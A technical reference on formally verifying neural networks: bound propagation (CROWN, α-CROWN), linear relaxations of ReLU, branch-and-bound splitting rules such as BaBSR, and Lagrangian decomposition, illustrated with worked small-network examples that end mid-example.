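# Gradient-Based Bound Tightening and Batch Splitting in Neural-Network Verification

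## Proving a property by splitting and bounding

Neural-network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, whereas testing tries only a sample of them. The network is a fixed function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result. Each entry belongs to one neuron. A verifier is a program that takes the network, the region and the required property and searches for a proof or a counterexample.

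Even specifying what a network is required to do is difficult. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that anyone who could would probably not need a network. Narrower requirements can be stated precisely. The standard one is adversarial robustness, which requires that a small change to an image not change the class the network assigns to it.

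### The verification problem

Suppose that the network gives a score to each class and that the highest score wins. Let x₀ be an image that the network correctly puts in class c, and let every pixel vary by at most ε. The allowed images form a box around x₀. For some other class t, define

f(x) = (score of c at x) − (score of t at x).

If f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the box, no allowed change puts t ahead of c. Repeating the proof for every wrong class establishes robustness at x₀. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) builds the subtraction into the network by subtracting the last layer's weights for t from its weights for c, which leaves a single output. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) puts most properties in the literature into the same form: a single-output network f, a region C, and the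 question of whether f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C.

Properties other than robustness can be written in the same form. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that if the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500. The conditions on distance and speed describe a box of inputs, and f is 1500 minus the score.

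The property holds exactly when the minimum of f over the box is zero or more. A complete verifier can always determine whether this is true, given enough time. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the minimum. The bound is sound if it never exceeds the true minimum, so a sound bound of zero or more proves the property. A negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be zero or more.

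A whole verifier can also be called sound, meaning that the property holds whenever the verifier answers "yes". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "undecided" would be sound, but it is hard to make a verifier both sound and complete.

### Why an exact answer is expensive

These networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(h) = max(0, h), as their non-linear function. It leaves a positive input unchanged (the neuron is active) and turns a negative one into zero (the neuron is inactive). Let l and u be lower and upper bounds on a neuron's input h over the box. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active everywhere in the box and outputs h. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive everywhere in the box and outputs zero. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is *unstable*, meaning the bounds allow its input to take either sign. Loose bounds can make a neuron look unstable even when its input never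 changes sign in the box.

Without unstable neurons, f would be linear on the box and its minimum could be computed directly. Each unstable neuron adds an on/off choice, so a naive search over a network with n ReLUs may have to solve up to 2ⁿ linear sub-problems, as Katz and colleagues point out.

They also argued that searching for a counterexample is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of puzzles whose solutions are quick to check but for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. They therefore expected their own algorithm to perform poorly in the worst case. Their proof translates one such puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each naming three true/false variables or their negations, and the task is to find an assignment that makes every clause true. With 0 for false and 1 for true, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals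 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. The sum of these expressions equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. Since a network's inputs are real numbers, additional neurons have to force each input close to 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this forcing step does not work as written, and that the other half of the proof, which claims that a counterexample is always quick to check, lacks a bound on how many digits the counterexample needs. They saw no reason to doubt the result and repaired both halves. For the second half, they guess whether each ReLU is active. This leaves a linear program, a problem with only linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit. All the difficulty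 comes from the on/off choices, which are what a verifier splits on.

Verification can be hard even for small or simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough to make it hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, deciding whether the output stays at or above ½ is coNP-complete. The "co" marks the complement of finding a counterexample, which is proving that none exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) identifies this as the problem that complete verifiers solve.

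Approximating the minimum is also hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish a network whose minimum is 0 from one whose minimum is above a given positive threshold. Unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time bounding method can stay within a fixed distance of the true minimum on all networks. These results describe the worst case, and many practical instances are far easier. In their aircraft experiments, Katz and colleagues could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs.

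### Replacing the ReLU by straight lines

Since the bends in the ReLUs cause the trouble, a bounding method replaces each unstable ReLU by something linear that contains it. This is a linear relaxation. The version in widest use goes back to Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Write h for the neuron's input and g for its output, with l ≤ h ≤ u. Instead of g = max(0, h), require only

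- g ≥ 0,
- g ≥ h,
- g ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

The third inequality keeps g on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the three inequalities define a triangle in the (h, g) plane with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's graph forms the two lower sides. Every true pair (h, g) lies in the triangle, so the minimum of f over the relaxed constraints is a sound lower bound on the true minimum. The bound can be lower than the true minimum because the triangle also contains pairs that a ReLU can't produce, such as a positive output at h = 0.

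The triangle's area is ½·u·|l|, so tighter bounds l and u on h shrink it. Both bounds must be known before the relaxation can start. Ehlers first computes them by interval arithmetic, which carries a range for each neuron forward through the network and takes the worst case at every addition.

### Bound propagation, step by step

A linear-programming solver can work with the triangles directly, but it is slow. Bound propagation is faster. It keeps one upper and one lower line per neuron, so it can carry a single linear expression backward from the output to the input. The standard examples are DeepPoly and CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced. Xu and colleagues group these and related methods under the name LiRPA.

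For an unstable neuron the two lines are

α·h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any value between 0 and 1, since all of these keep it below the ReLU. CROWN's default is α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, ½(1 − α)u² + ½αl², which is linear in α and therefore smallest at one end of the range. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes DeepPoly's relaxation as also having two cases. Minimizing the area is only a rule of thumb for getting a good bound on f, and later work chose the slopes by gradient instead.

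The slope still matters a good deal. Fast-Lin, CROWN's predecessor, made the lower line parallel to the upper one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on the small colour images of CIFAR-10. CROWN raised the average ε for which the bound proved robustness against a chosen wrong class from Fast-Lin's 0.00134 to 0.00169, or 26%. The average computing time rose from about 9 to about 17 seconds.

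With the lines in place, the procedure for a lower bound on f runs as follows.

1. Write f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each ReLU output by one of its lines. Where its weight is positive, use the lower line, since a smaller output makes f smaller. Where its weight is negative, use the upper line, since a larger output makes f smaller. Stable neurons need no choice, because they are already linear.
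3. Each neuron's input h is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute that sum and collect terms. The result is a linear lower bound on f in terms of the previous layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's input remains, which gives f(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box.
5. Minimise a·x + b over the box. Each coordinate acts alone: put xᵢ at its lower limit where aᵢ is positive and at its upper limit where aᵢ is negative. For a box of radius ε around x₀ the minimum is a·x₀ + b − ε·Σ|aᵢ|.

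The same procedure computes the hidden-layer bounds, the limits l and u of each hidden neuron, by treating that neuron as the output and working layer by layer from the input. Zhang and colleagues report that bounding a network with m layers of n neurons takes on the order of m²n³ operations in total. They bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while Reluplex could need hours for an exact answer on a 300-neuron network. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one bounding pass takes about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients in training and suits the same hardware.

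A network from Bollig's lecture notes is small enough to work through by hand. It has inputs x₁ and x₂ and three hidden neurons with inputs h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = −x₂. Its output, ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(h₃), is the larger of x₁ and x₂. Let both inputs range from 1 to 3, and let the property be that the output never exceeds 3.5. Then

f = 3.5 − ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) + ReLU(h₃),

and its true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds. Here h₂ runs from 1 to 3 and is always active, h₃ runs from −3 to −1 and is always inactive, and h₁ runs from −2 to 2 and is unstable. The weight on ReLU(h₁) is negative, which calls for the upper line, ½h₁ + 1. Substituting gives f ≥ 2.5 − ½h₁ − h₂ = 2.5 − ½x₁ − ½x₂. Both coefficients are negative, so the minimum is at x₁ = x₂ = 3, where the bound equals −0.5.

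Interval arithmetic gives a looser bound, −1.5, because it lets ReLU(h₁) reach 2 and ReLU(h₂) reach 3 at the same time, although the first requires x₂ = 1 and the second x₂ = 3. Back-substitution avoids this by keeping x₂ in the expression as one variable. Its bound is still negative, however, so the property remains unproved even though it is true. The remaining gap comes from the upper line, which has the value 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 3, where the neuron's input h₁ and true output are both 0.

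### The branch-and-bound loop

When the bound is too loose to prove the property, a complete verifier splits the problem into sub-domains using branch and bound, a general method from combinatorial optimisation. Bunel and colleagues showed in 2018 that many earlier complete verifiers were instances of this method. The verifier keeps a list of undecided sub-domains, which at first holds only the whole box.

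1. Take a sub-domain from the list and choose an unstable neuron in it.
2. Split the sub-domain in two by adding the split constraint h ≥ 0 on one side and h < 0 on the other. The chosen ReLU is now linear on both sides.
3. Compute a lower bound on f for each new sub-domain. Discard those with a bound of zero or more, and return the others to the list.

The loop stops when it proves or disproves the property. The sub-domains together cover the whole box, so the smallest of their lower bounds is a lower bound for the box. If this bound is at least zero, the property holds. Finding an input in the box with f(x) < 0 disproves it. In practice, the program also has a time limit and returns "inconclusive" if it reaches that limit first.

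Finding counterexamples is largely separate from splitting and bounding. In the pipeline that Li and colleagues describe, a gradient-based attack first searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds none, a single bounding pass tries to prove the property, and splitting begins only if that also fails. The attack then runs again on the sub-domains that splitting creates.

In the example above, splitting once on h₁ proves the property. Where h₁ ≥ 0, ReLU(h₁) is x₁ − x₂ and f becomes 3.5 − x₁, which is at least 0.5 on the box. Where h₁ < 0, ReLU(h₁) is 0 and f becomes 3.5 − x₂, which is also at least 0.5. Both lower bounds are positive, so the list is empty.

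Verifiers can also split the input box, halving it along one coordinate. Li and colleagues do this for control problems. It works badly for images because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. The number of pieces can also grow exponentially when splitting neurons. If every neuron in one of the 300-ReLU aircraft networks needed a split, the number of leaves would have 91 digits. The search ends early only if the bounds are good enough to discard most branches near the top of the tree, so the choice of neuron matters. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would raise the bound and takes the neuron with the highest score. Bounding still takes most of the computation, and its speed and tightness largely determine which problems a verifier can finish.

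### Two sources of looseness

A sub-domain's lower bound can fall short of the true minimum for two different reasons, and they need different remedies.

The first is *relaxation error*. The lines around an unstable ReLU allow outputs that the ReLU never produces, as the upper line did at h₁ = 0 above. Better hidden-layer bounds and better slopes reduce this error. Splitting removes it one neuron at a time, and no relaxation is left at a leaf, where every unstable neuron has been split.

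Second, the bounding method may *drop constraints*. After a split, bound propagation treats the chosen ReLU as linear, but its last step still minimises over the whole box, including inputs that violate the split constraint. This did not loosen the bound in the example, because the side with h₁ ≥ 0, which is the half of the box where x₁ ≥ x₂, includes points with x₁ = 3, where the minimum lies.

Ignoring split constraints generally loosens the bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with inputs x and y between −1 and 1. Bound propagation puts x + y between −2 and 2 and cannot use a split constraint such as x − y ≥ 0. This constraint doesn't change the range of x + y, since both extremes have x = y, but it does change the range of 2x − y. The minimum of 2x − y over the whole square is −3, at x = −1 and y = 1, and the constraint raises it to −1.

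Further splitting does not remove this second kind of looseness, because every split adds another constraint that the method drops. At a leaf, it is the only kind left. The dropped constraints may even contradict one another, in which case the sub-domain is empty and any bound on it is irrelevant. A linear program keeps the split constraints, so its only looseness is relaxation error, but it takes far more computation to solve.

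### A small network for later use

The following network, made up for this reference, is small enough to show both effects with exact numbers. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = x − 0.5, f(x) = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂).

Over the input range h₁ runs from −1 to 1 and h₂ from −1.5 to 0.5, so both neurons are unstable. Two neurons allow four combinations of signs, but only three of them occur:

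| Sign of h₁ | Sign of h₂ | Inputs | True value of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | −1 ≤ x < 0 | 0 |
| non-negative | negative | 0 ≤ x < 0.5 | x |
| non-negative | non-negative | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.5 |
| negative | non-negative | none | – |

The true minimum is 0, so the property f(x) ≥ 0 holds with zero margin. On any sub-domain that contains an input x ≤ 0, any loose lower bound is negative, so it neither proves nor disproves the property.

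## Linear programs as the bounding step, 2017 to 2020

Before 2020, most complete verifiers bounded each sub-domain by solving a linear program (LP), which keeps the split constraints but is expensive.

### Split constraints inside the program

Ehlers built his verifier, Planet, from two existing kinds of solver. A satisfiability solver, which searches for true/false assignments, chooses which neurons to make active or inactive. Before each new choice, an LP solver checks whether the choices so far can hold together. Its program contains the input box, the equations of the linear layers, the triangle for every unstable neuron and the condition that the output violates the property. For each neuron that Planet has already split, it adds constraints that make the ReLU exact:

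- active: g = h and h ≥ 0,
- inactive: g = 0 and h ≤ 0.

If no point satisfies all the constraints, the solver returns "infeasible" and Planet discards the sub-domain without splitting it further. The program is infeasible when the relaxation rules out a violation of the property, or when the split constraints conflict and the sub-domain is empty. In the small network above, the combination "h₁ negative, h₂ non-negative" adds the constraints x ≤ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0 to the program. No x satisfies both, so the solver returns "infeasible", and Planet needs no separate check for empty sub-domains.

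At a leaf no triangles remain, so the program describes the network exactly. Either the program is infeasible, or its minimum is the true minimum of f on that sub-domain and a real input attains it. The number of leaves is finite, so the search must end with a proof or a counterexample. Xu and colleagues observe that earlier work usually assumed this completeness, and they point out that it depends on the feasibility check.

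Planet spent most of its time solving LPs. On a digit-recognition network with 1,341 nodes, it took under two minutes to prove that changing the inner pixels of one image by up to 8% could not change the network's classification from 3 to 4. When the limit was 12%, Planet had no answer after four hours.

### A common framework

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, compared Planet and Reluplex as two versions of the branch-and-bound loop. Such a loop needs a rule for picking the next sub-domain, a way of splitting it and a method of bounding it. Both verifiers split a neuron into its active and inactive cases, but Planet bounds the sub-domains with the triangle relaxation, while Reluplex uses a looser one that replaces the triangle's slanted upper line with the flat limit g ≤ u. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 1, the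 looser relaxation has an area of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the triangle.

*A Unified View* treats the parts of a verifier as interchangeable. Its new verifiers minimise f with an LP and always take the sub-domain with the lowest bound first. They also recompute the hidden-layer bounds in every sub-domain, whereas Planet computes its relaxation once. On 188 properties of the aircraft networks, the best new verifier solved 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. The new verifier spent longer on each sub-domain than Reluplex (1.8 seconds against 0.3) but needed far fewer of them. Part of the gap may come from software, since Reluplex used a free LP library and the new verifiers used Gurobi, a faster commercial solver.

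### Splitting inputs or neurons

That best verifier split the input box. It estimated the bounds on the two halves that splitting along each of the five inputs would produce, then split along the input whose worse half had the highest bound. Input splitting never creates conflicting sub-domains, because half of a box always contains inputs. It also tightens the bounds in every hidden layer, while splitting a neuron may do little for the layers before it.

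Halving the range of every input once gives only 32 boxes for an aircraft network with five inputs, but the exponential growth noted earlier rules this out for images. Halving the ranges of only a few image inputs tightens the bounds very little. If a first-layer neuron weights all 3,072 CIFAR-10 inputs about equally, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by about one part in 6,144.

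Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give two other reasons against input splitting. Choosing which input to split takes more computation as the number of inputs grows, because the rule has to try each one. In a large network, the inputs are also only a small share of the places where a verifier could split. When they tested input splitting on digit-recognition networks, it solved some easy properties but did much worse than MIPplanet, which encodes each ReLU's on/off choice as a 0/1 variable and solves the whole problem with Gurobi. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) treats the matter as settled and considers only neuron splits. Neuron splits, however, can lead to conflicting constraints.

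### The BaBSR rule

A network can have thousands of unstable neurons, and computing the exact benefit of each split would take two LPs. BaBSR, Bunel and colleagues' rule for neuron splits, replaces those LPs with an estimate from a single backward pass.

The estimate starts from a fast bound by Wong and Kolter, a form of bound propagation in which both lines around an unstable ReLU have slope s = u/(u − l). The backward pass gives the weight w with which each ReLU's output enters the bound on f. Let b be the neuron's bias, the constant in its input h. Splitting the neuron changes two terms:

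- If w is negative, the bound uses the upper line, whose height at h = 0 is u|l|/(u − l). This lowers the bound by |w|·u|l|/(u − l), and the split removes the loss.
- The bias contributes s·w·b before the split. Afterwards it contributes 0 on the inactive side and w·b on the active side, a change of −s·w·b or (1 − s)·w·b.

BaBSR takes the less favourable of the two bias changes, adds the recovered loss and uses the absolute value as the score:

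score = | min(−s·w·b, (1 − s)·w·b) + max(−w, 0)·u|l|/(u − l) |.

It splits the neuron with the highest score. The formula leaves out the split's effect on earlier layers, because computing that effect would require a separate backward pass for each candidate. Bunel and colleagues found that the two terms it keeps generally dominate when the weights within each layer have similar magnitudes.

In the small network, neuron h₁ has w = 1 and b = 0, so its score is 0. Neuron h₂ has w = −1, b = −0.5, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, which gives s = 0.25, bias changes of −0.125 and 0.375, and a recovered loss of 0.375. Its score is therefore 0.25, and BaBSR splits h₂. The LP bound before any split is −0.25. Splitting h₂ raises it to 0 on one side and 0.5 on the other, which proves the property without further splits. Splitting h₁ instead leaves the bound at −0.25 on both sides if the bounds on h₂ do not change.

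When neurons in a layer are strongly correlated, splitting one changes the bounds of the others, which the rule's score does not account for. If all scores are close to zero, they carry little information, and BaBSR chooses by other means, such as picking a neuron at random. On a digit network with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR clearly beat MIPplanet on easy properties but lost narrowly on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the estimates become unreliable after many splits.

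### Learning which neuron to split

An alternative called strong branching tries every candidate split, bounds both resulting sub-domains and keeps the best split. It needs few splits but takes far too long to choose each one. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second network to imitate strong branching with less computation.

Their model is a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node of a graph from the node's own data and its neighbours' vectors. The graph is the network under verification, with its neurons as nodes and its weights on the edges. Each hidden neuron's data include its bounds, its bias and values from the LP solution. The model updates the vectors layer by layer, forward and then backward, for several rounds. The forward sweep is meant to capture how loose the relaxation is at a neuron, and the backward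 sweep is meant to capture how a split there would affect later layers. A small network then turns each vector into a score.

For training, Lu and Kumar measured the benefit of a split by

m = (min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L) / (−2L),

where L is the negative bound before the split and L₁ and L₂ are the bounds after it. If both sides reach zero, m is 1. If neither improves, m is 0. In the small network, m is 1 for h₂ and 0 for h₁. The training penalises the model for ranking a clearly worse split above a better one, and ignores the order among splits of similar value. Even collecting this data was costly, so they ran strong branching only on candidates that BaBSR favoured plus a random sample from every layer.

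The model tends to repeat a bad choice because the two new sub-domains closely resemble their parent. The verifier therefore uses a simple hand-written rule whenever the model's choice improves the bound too little.

On CIFAR-10 networks, the learned rule cut the average number of branches from 579 to 286 on easy properties and from 2,494 to 995 on hard ones, counting only properties that every method solved. The rule, trained on one small network, gave similar reductions on a wider and a deeper one. All the networks were modest in size because the computation needed to solve each LP limited how large they could be.

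Both rules have since had successors. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes FSB as the best rule in the verifier α,β-CROWN, and *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a splitting rule with reinforcement learning.

### One program per sub-domain

Better splitting reduced the number of LPs but not the time needed to solve each one. On a digit network with 4,804 ReLUs, one LP took more than two seconds on a single processor core. At that rate a verifier can bound fewer than 1,800 sub-domains in an hour. Bunel and colleagues called LPs the main bottleneck of branch and bound. General-purpose solvers also gained little from GPUs, which are fast when they apply the same operation to many problems at once.

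The time needed to solve LPs also limited how tight the relaxation could be. Computing the best hidden-layer bounds takes two LPs per neuron, one for l and one for u, or up to 9,608 for this network in every sub-domain. A version that did this solved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds. BaBSR therefore sets these bounds before it builds the LP. After a split, it sets the chosen neuron's l or u to zero, then updates the other bounds with interval arithmetic or Wong and Kolter's method, whichever gives the tighter bound. The LP then finds the exact minimum over the resulting triangles but cannot shrink them.

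### Lagrangian decomposition

One way to avoid the solver was to solve the same LP with a method suited to GPUs. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) split the LP by layer. The first piece holds the input box and the first linear layer. Each later piece holds the relaxed ReLUs of one layer and the linear layer that follows.

Neighbouring pieces share the inputs h of the neurons on the boundary between them. The method gives each piece its own copy, h in the earlier piece and h′ in the later one. The original program requires h′ = h. The decomposition drops this requirement and adds a price for disagreement:

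q(ρ) = min [ f + Σ ρ·(h′ − h) ],

where the sum runs over the boundaries and ρ holds one multiplier per neuron. Now each piece can be minimised alone, without a solver. In the first piece, each input goes to one end of its range. For an unstable ReLU, the minimum lies at a corner of the triangle, so it is enough to compare three values.

Every choice of ρ gives a sound bound. The copies agree and the extra term is zero at any point that satisfies the original program, so q(ρ) cannot exceed the LP's minimum. By strong duality for linear programs, the maximum of q(ρ) equals that minimum whenever the program is feasible.

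In the small network, ρ = (0, 0) gives a bound of −0.5. The later piece sets h₁ to zero or less and h₂ to 0.5, although h₂ = 0.5 requires x = 1 and therefore h₁ = 1. With ρ = (−0.25, 0.25), the bound rises to −0.25, which is the LP's value.

To find good multipliers, the method starts from some ρ, minimises every piece and moves ρ in the direction of the disagreement h′ − h. It must repeat this many times because a small change in ρ can make a minimum jump from one corner of a triangle to another, so large steps overshoot. Bunel and colleagues used 160 iterations per bound for this method and 100 for a variant that also penalises the squared disagreement. Both start from the parent sub-domain's multipliers. One iteration of the simpler method uses the same operations as a forward and a backward pass through the network. Stopping early gives a looser but still sound bound.

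The GPU could process 200 to 300 sub-domains at once. With BaBSR choosing the splits and a one-hour limit, the variant left 6.8% of properties unsolved on the deepest test network, compared with 54% for Gurobi. Gurobi ran on one processor core, so the comparison also reflects the difference in hardware. A follow-up, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), addressed both bounding and splitting.

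### Bound propagation in a supporting role

Bound propagation needs one backward pass, compared with a hundred or more for the decomposition. Verifiers already used it to set hidden-layer bounds and to score splits, but rarely to decide whether to discard a sub-domain. In 2017, Bunel and colleagues had described Wong and Kolter's bounds as very fast but quite loose compared with those from actual optimisation. Lu and Kumar accepted rough estimates for the many hidden-layer bounds but wanted a tight bound on the output, because a loose one leads to unnecessary splits. Ten extra splits on every branch would multiply the number of leaves by 1,024.

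According to Xu and colleagues, researchers in 2020 generally thought bound propagation was too loose to replace LPs in a complete search. That view was based largely on versions that set their slopes by a fixed formula, such as Wong and Kolter's u/(u − l).

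## Tightening bounds by gradient, 2020

Bound propagation does not require a fixed formula for the slope α. In November 2020, Xu and colleagues used a gradient method to choose the slopes, aiming to make the lower bound on f as high as possible. Wang and colleagues note that this technique is sometimes called α-CROWN. It can produce bounds as tight as those from a linear program, and sometimes tighter, in much less computing time.

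### Choosing the slopes

Write α, from here on, for the whole list of slopes in the network, each between 0 and 1. Back-substitution with any such list gives a linear function L(x, α) that stays on or below f everywhere in the box, so its minimum over the box is a sound bound. The best bound of this kind is

max over α in [0, 1] of ( min over x in C of L(x, α) ).

The inner minimum still has the closed form a·x₀ + b − ε·Σ|aᵢ|, where a and b now depend on the slopes, so only the outer maximum requires a search.

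Equation 9 of *Fast and Complete* has "min" over both α and x for the lower bound. This looks like a slip, since minimising over α would select the loosest of the sound bounds, and the surrounding text is about tightening. Wang and colleagues' version has a maximum over α. An upper bound on f instead takes the minimum over α of the maximum over x.

The search is projected gradient ascent. Each step does the following:

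1. Run bound propagation with the current slopes.
2. Compute the derivative of the resulting bound with respect to every slope.
3. Move each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound.
4. Reset any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1.

Software for training networks already computes such derivatives automatically. This method uses them to adjust the slopes instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

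Every list of slopes gives a sound bound, so the search can stop after any step, even before it converges. The bound doesn't have to improve at every step, because the verifier can keep the best one it has found. Verification only requires the bound to reach zero, so tightening it further is unnecessary.

Xu and colleagues took 100 steps for the whole box and 10 for each sub-domain. This difference makes sense because the verifier bounds the whole box once but may have to bound tens of thousands of sub-domains. They stopped early once the bound was positive or no longer improved. Wang and colleagues later used 20 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each variable. Their learning rate for the slopes started at 0.1 and shrank by 2% per step.

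All of this takes more computation than a single bounding pass, but each pass is fast. On their poster for the paper, Xu and colleagues describe bound propagation as about 100 times as fast as an LP verifier. In the paper, they estimate that bounding with optimised slopes can still be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP.

### The small network again

Take the network from the first section, with x between −1 and 1 and

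h₁ = x, h₂ = x − 0.5, f = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂).

The weight on ReLU(h₁) is positive, so bound propagation uses the lower line α·x. The weight on ReLU(h₂) is negative, so it uses the upper line. With l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, that line is 0.25·h₂ + 0.375, or 0.25x + 0.25. Subtracting gives

f ≥ (α − 0.25)·x − 0.25,

and the minimum over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is

−|α − 0.25| − 0.25.

Only the slope for h₁ appears, since the upper line has no free slope.

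For h₁, u and |l| are both 1, so CROWN's rule sets α = 1. In this network that is the worst slope available, and the bound is −1. The derivative of the bound is −1 as long as α is above 0.25, so a gradient step of size 0.25 lowers α by 0.25 each time:

| Step | α | Linear lower bound on f | Minimum over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75x − 0.25 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5x − 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25x − 0.25 | −0.5 |
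| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The best slope is 0.25 because the upper line for h₂ also rises by 0.25 per unit of x, so the two terms in x cancel. CROWN's rule instead minimises the area between the line and the ReLU for each neuron separately, so it cannot account for this cancellation.

The step size of 0.25 was convenient. With steps of 0.1, α would reach 0.3 and then alternate between 0.2 and 0.3, because the bound has a kink at 0.25 and its derivative doesn't shrink as α approaches it. The best bound found would be −0.3, which is slightly loose but still sound. Shrinking the steps over time reduces the error.

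The final bound of −0.25 is also the minimum of the triangle LP from the previous section. Since the bound is negative and the true minimum is 0, tightening alone does not prove the property, and the verifier has to split.

BaBSR chooses h₂ to split. Where h₂ is negative, ReLU(h₂) is 0 and the bound becomes −α. Where h₂ is non-negative, ReLU(h₂) is x − 0.5 and the bound becomes α − 0.5. Keeping the slope of 0.25 that was best for the whole box would give a bound of −0.25 on both sides, which doesn't prove the property. No single slope works, because the first side needs α = 0 and the second needs α of at least 0.5. The verifier therefore takes separate gradient steps on α in each new sub-domain, which here raises the bounds to 0 and 0.5 and proves the property.

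### Why the bound matches the linear program

Bound propagation and the LP both give −0.25, although the LP uses both lower sides of the triangle at once, g ≥ 0 and g ≥ h, and bound propagation uses only one line through the origin. It isn't obvious that a single line can do as well.

The reason is LP duality. We can multiply each constraint by a non-negative number, called a multiplier or dual variable, and add the results. If the sum reproduces the objective, it gives a lower bound on the LP's minimum, and the best such bound equals the minimum.

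Suppose that a ReLU's output g has weight w > 0 in the expression for f. Multiply g ≥ 0 by μ and g ≥ h by γ, with μ + γ = w, and add:

w·g ≥ γ·h, which is the same as g ≥ α·h with α = γ/(μ + γ).

The slope is therefore the share of the total weight that goes to the constraint g ≥ h. Setting α = 0 puts all the weight on the flat side of the triangle, and α = 1 puts it all on the side g = h. Choosing the slopes amounts to choosing the LP's multipliers. Where w is negative, only the upper line limits g from above, so there is no slope to choose.

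In the small network, the best multipliers are μ = 0.75 and γ = 0.25. The LP reaches its minimum at x = 0, where neuron h₁ is at the corner where the two lower sides of its triangle meet. CROWN's rule always sets the slope to 0 or 1, which uses only one of those sides, so it cannot reach the LP's value here.

The same result can be written as an exchange of minimum and maximum. The two lower sides of the triangle together say that g ≥ max(0, h), and max(0, h) is the largest value of α·h over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. So the LP computes

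min over x of ( max over α of [ (α − 0.25)·x − 0.25 ] ),

while gradient ascent on the slopes aims for the same expression with the maximum taken first. Taking the maximum first can never give a larger number, which is the soundness of the bound. Duality supplies the equality.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, worked out the connection for networks of any depth. They proved that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value, under the mild condition that the curves enclosing each activation function have bounded slope. They also showed that the backward pass of bound propagation evaluates the dual at one choice of multipliers. They call this a greedy solution because the pass sets the multipliers layer by layer with a fixed rule instead of optimising them. The pass is Fast-Lin if the rule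 uses the slope u/(u − l), and CROWN if it chooses the slope adaptively.

The looseness that had put people off bound propagation therefore came largely from the rule for choosing the slopes. Wang and colleagues later gave explicit formulas for converting LP multipliers to slopes and back. Their version also covers split constraints, using additional multipliers β.

The equality holds only when the slopes are optimal, the LP uses the same hidden-layer bounds, and there are no split constraints. Ten gradient steps usually won't reach the optimal slopes exactly. α-CROWN can do better than the LP only when their hidden-layer bounds differ.

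### Optimising the hidden-layer bounds as well

The LP uses fixed hidden-layer bounds l and u. α-CROWN computes l and u by bound propagation, as it does the bound on f, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Changing a slope can raise the bound on f directly, through the lines used to bound f, or indirectly, by narrowing l and u for a later neuron and so shrinking the gap between that neuron's lines.

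A second made-up network shows how much this can matter. Let x range from −1 to 2, and let

s = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), f = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s).

Here s equals |x|, which is never negative, so both ReLUs in f are always active and f = (s + 1) − s = 1 for every input. Suppose the property to prove is f ≥ 0.5.

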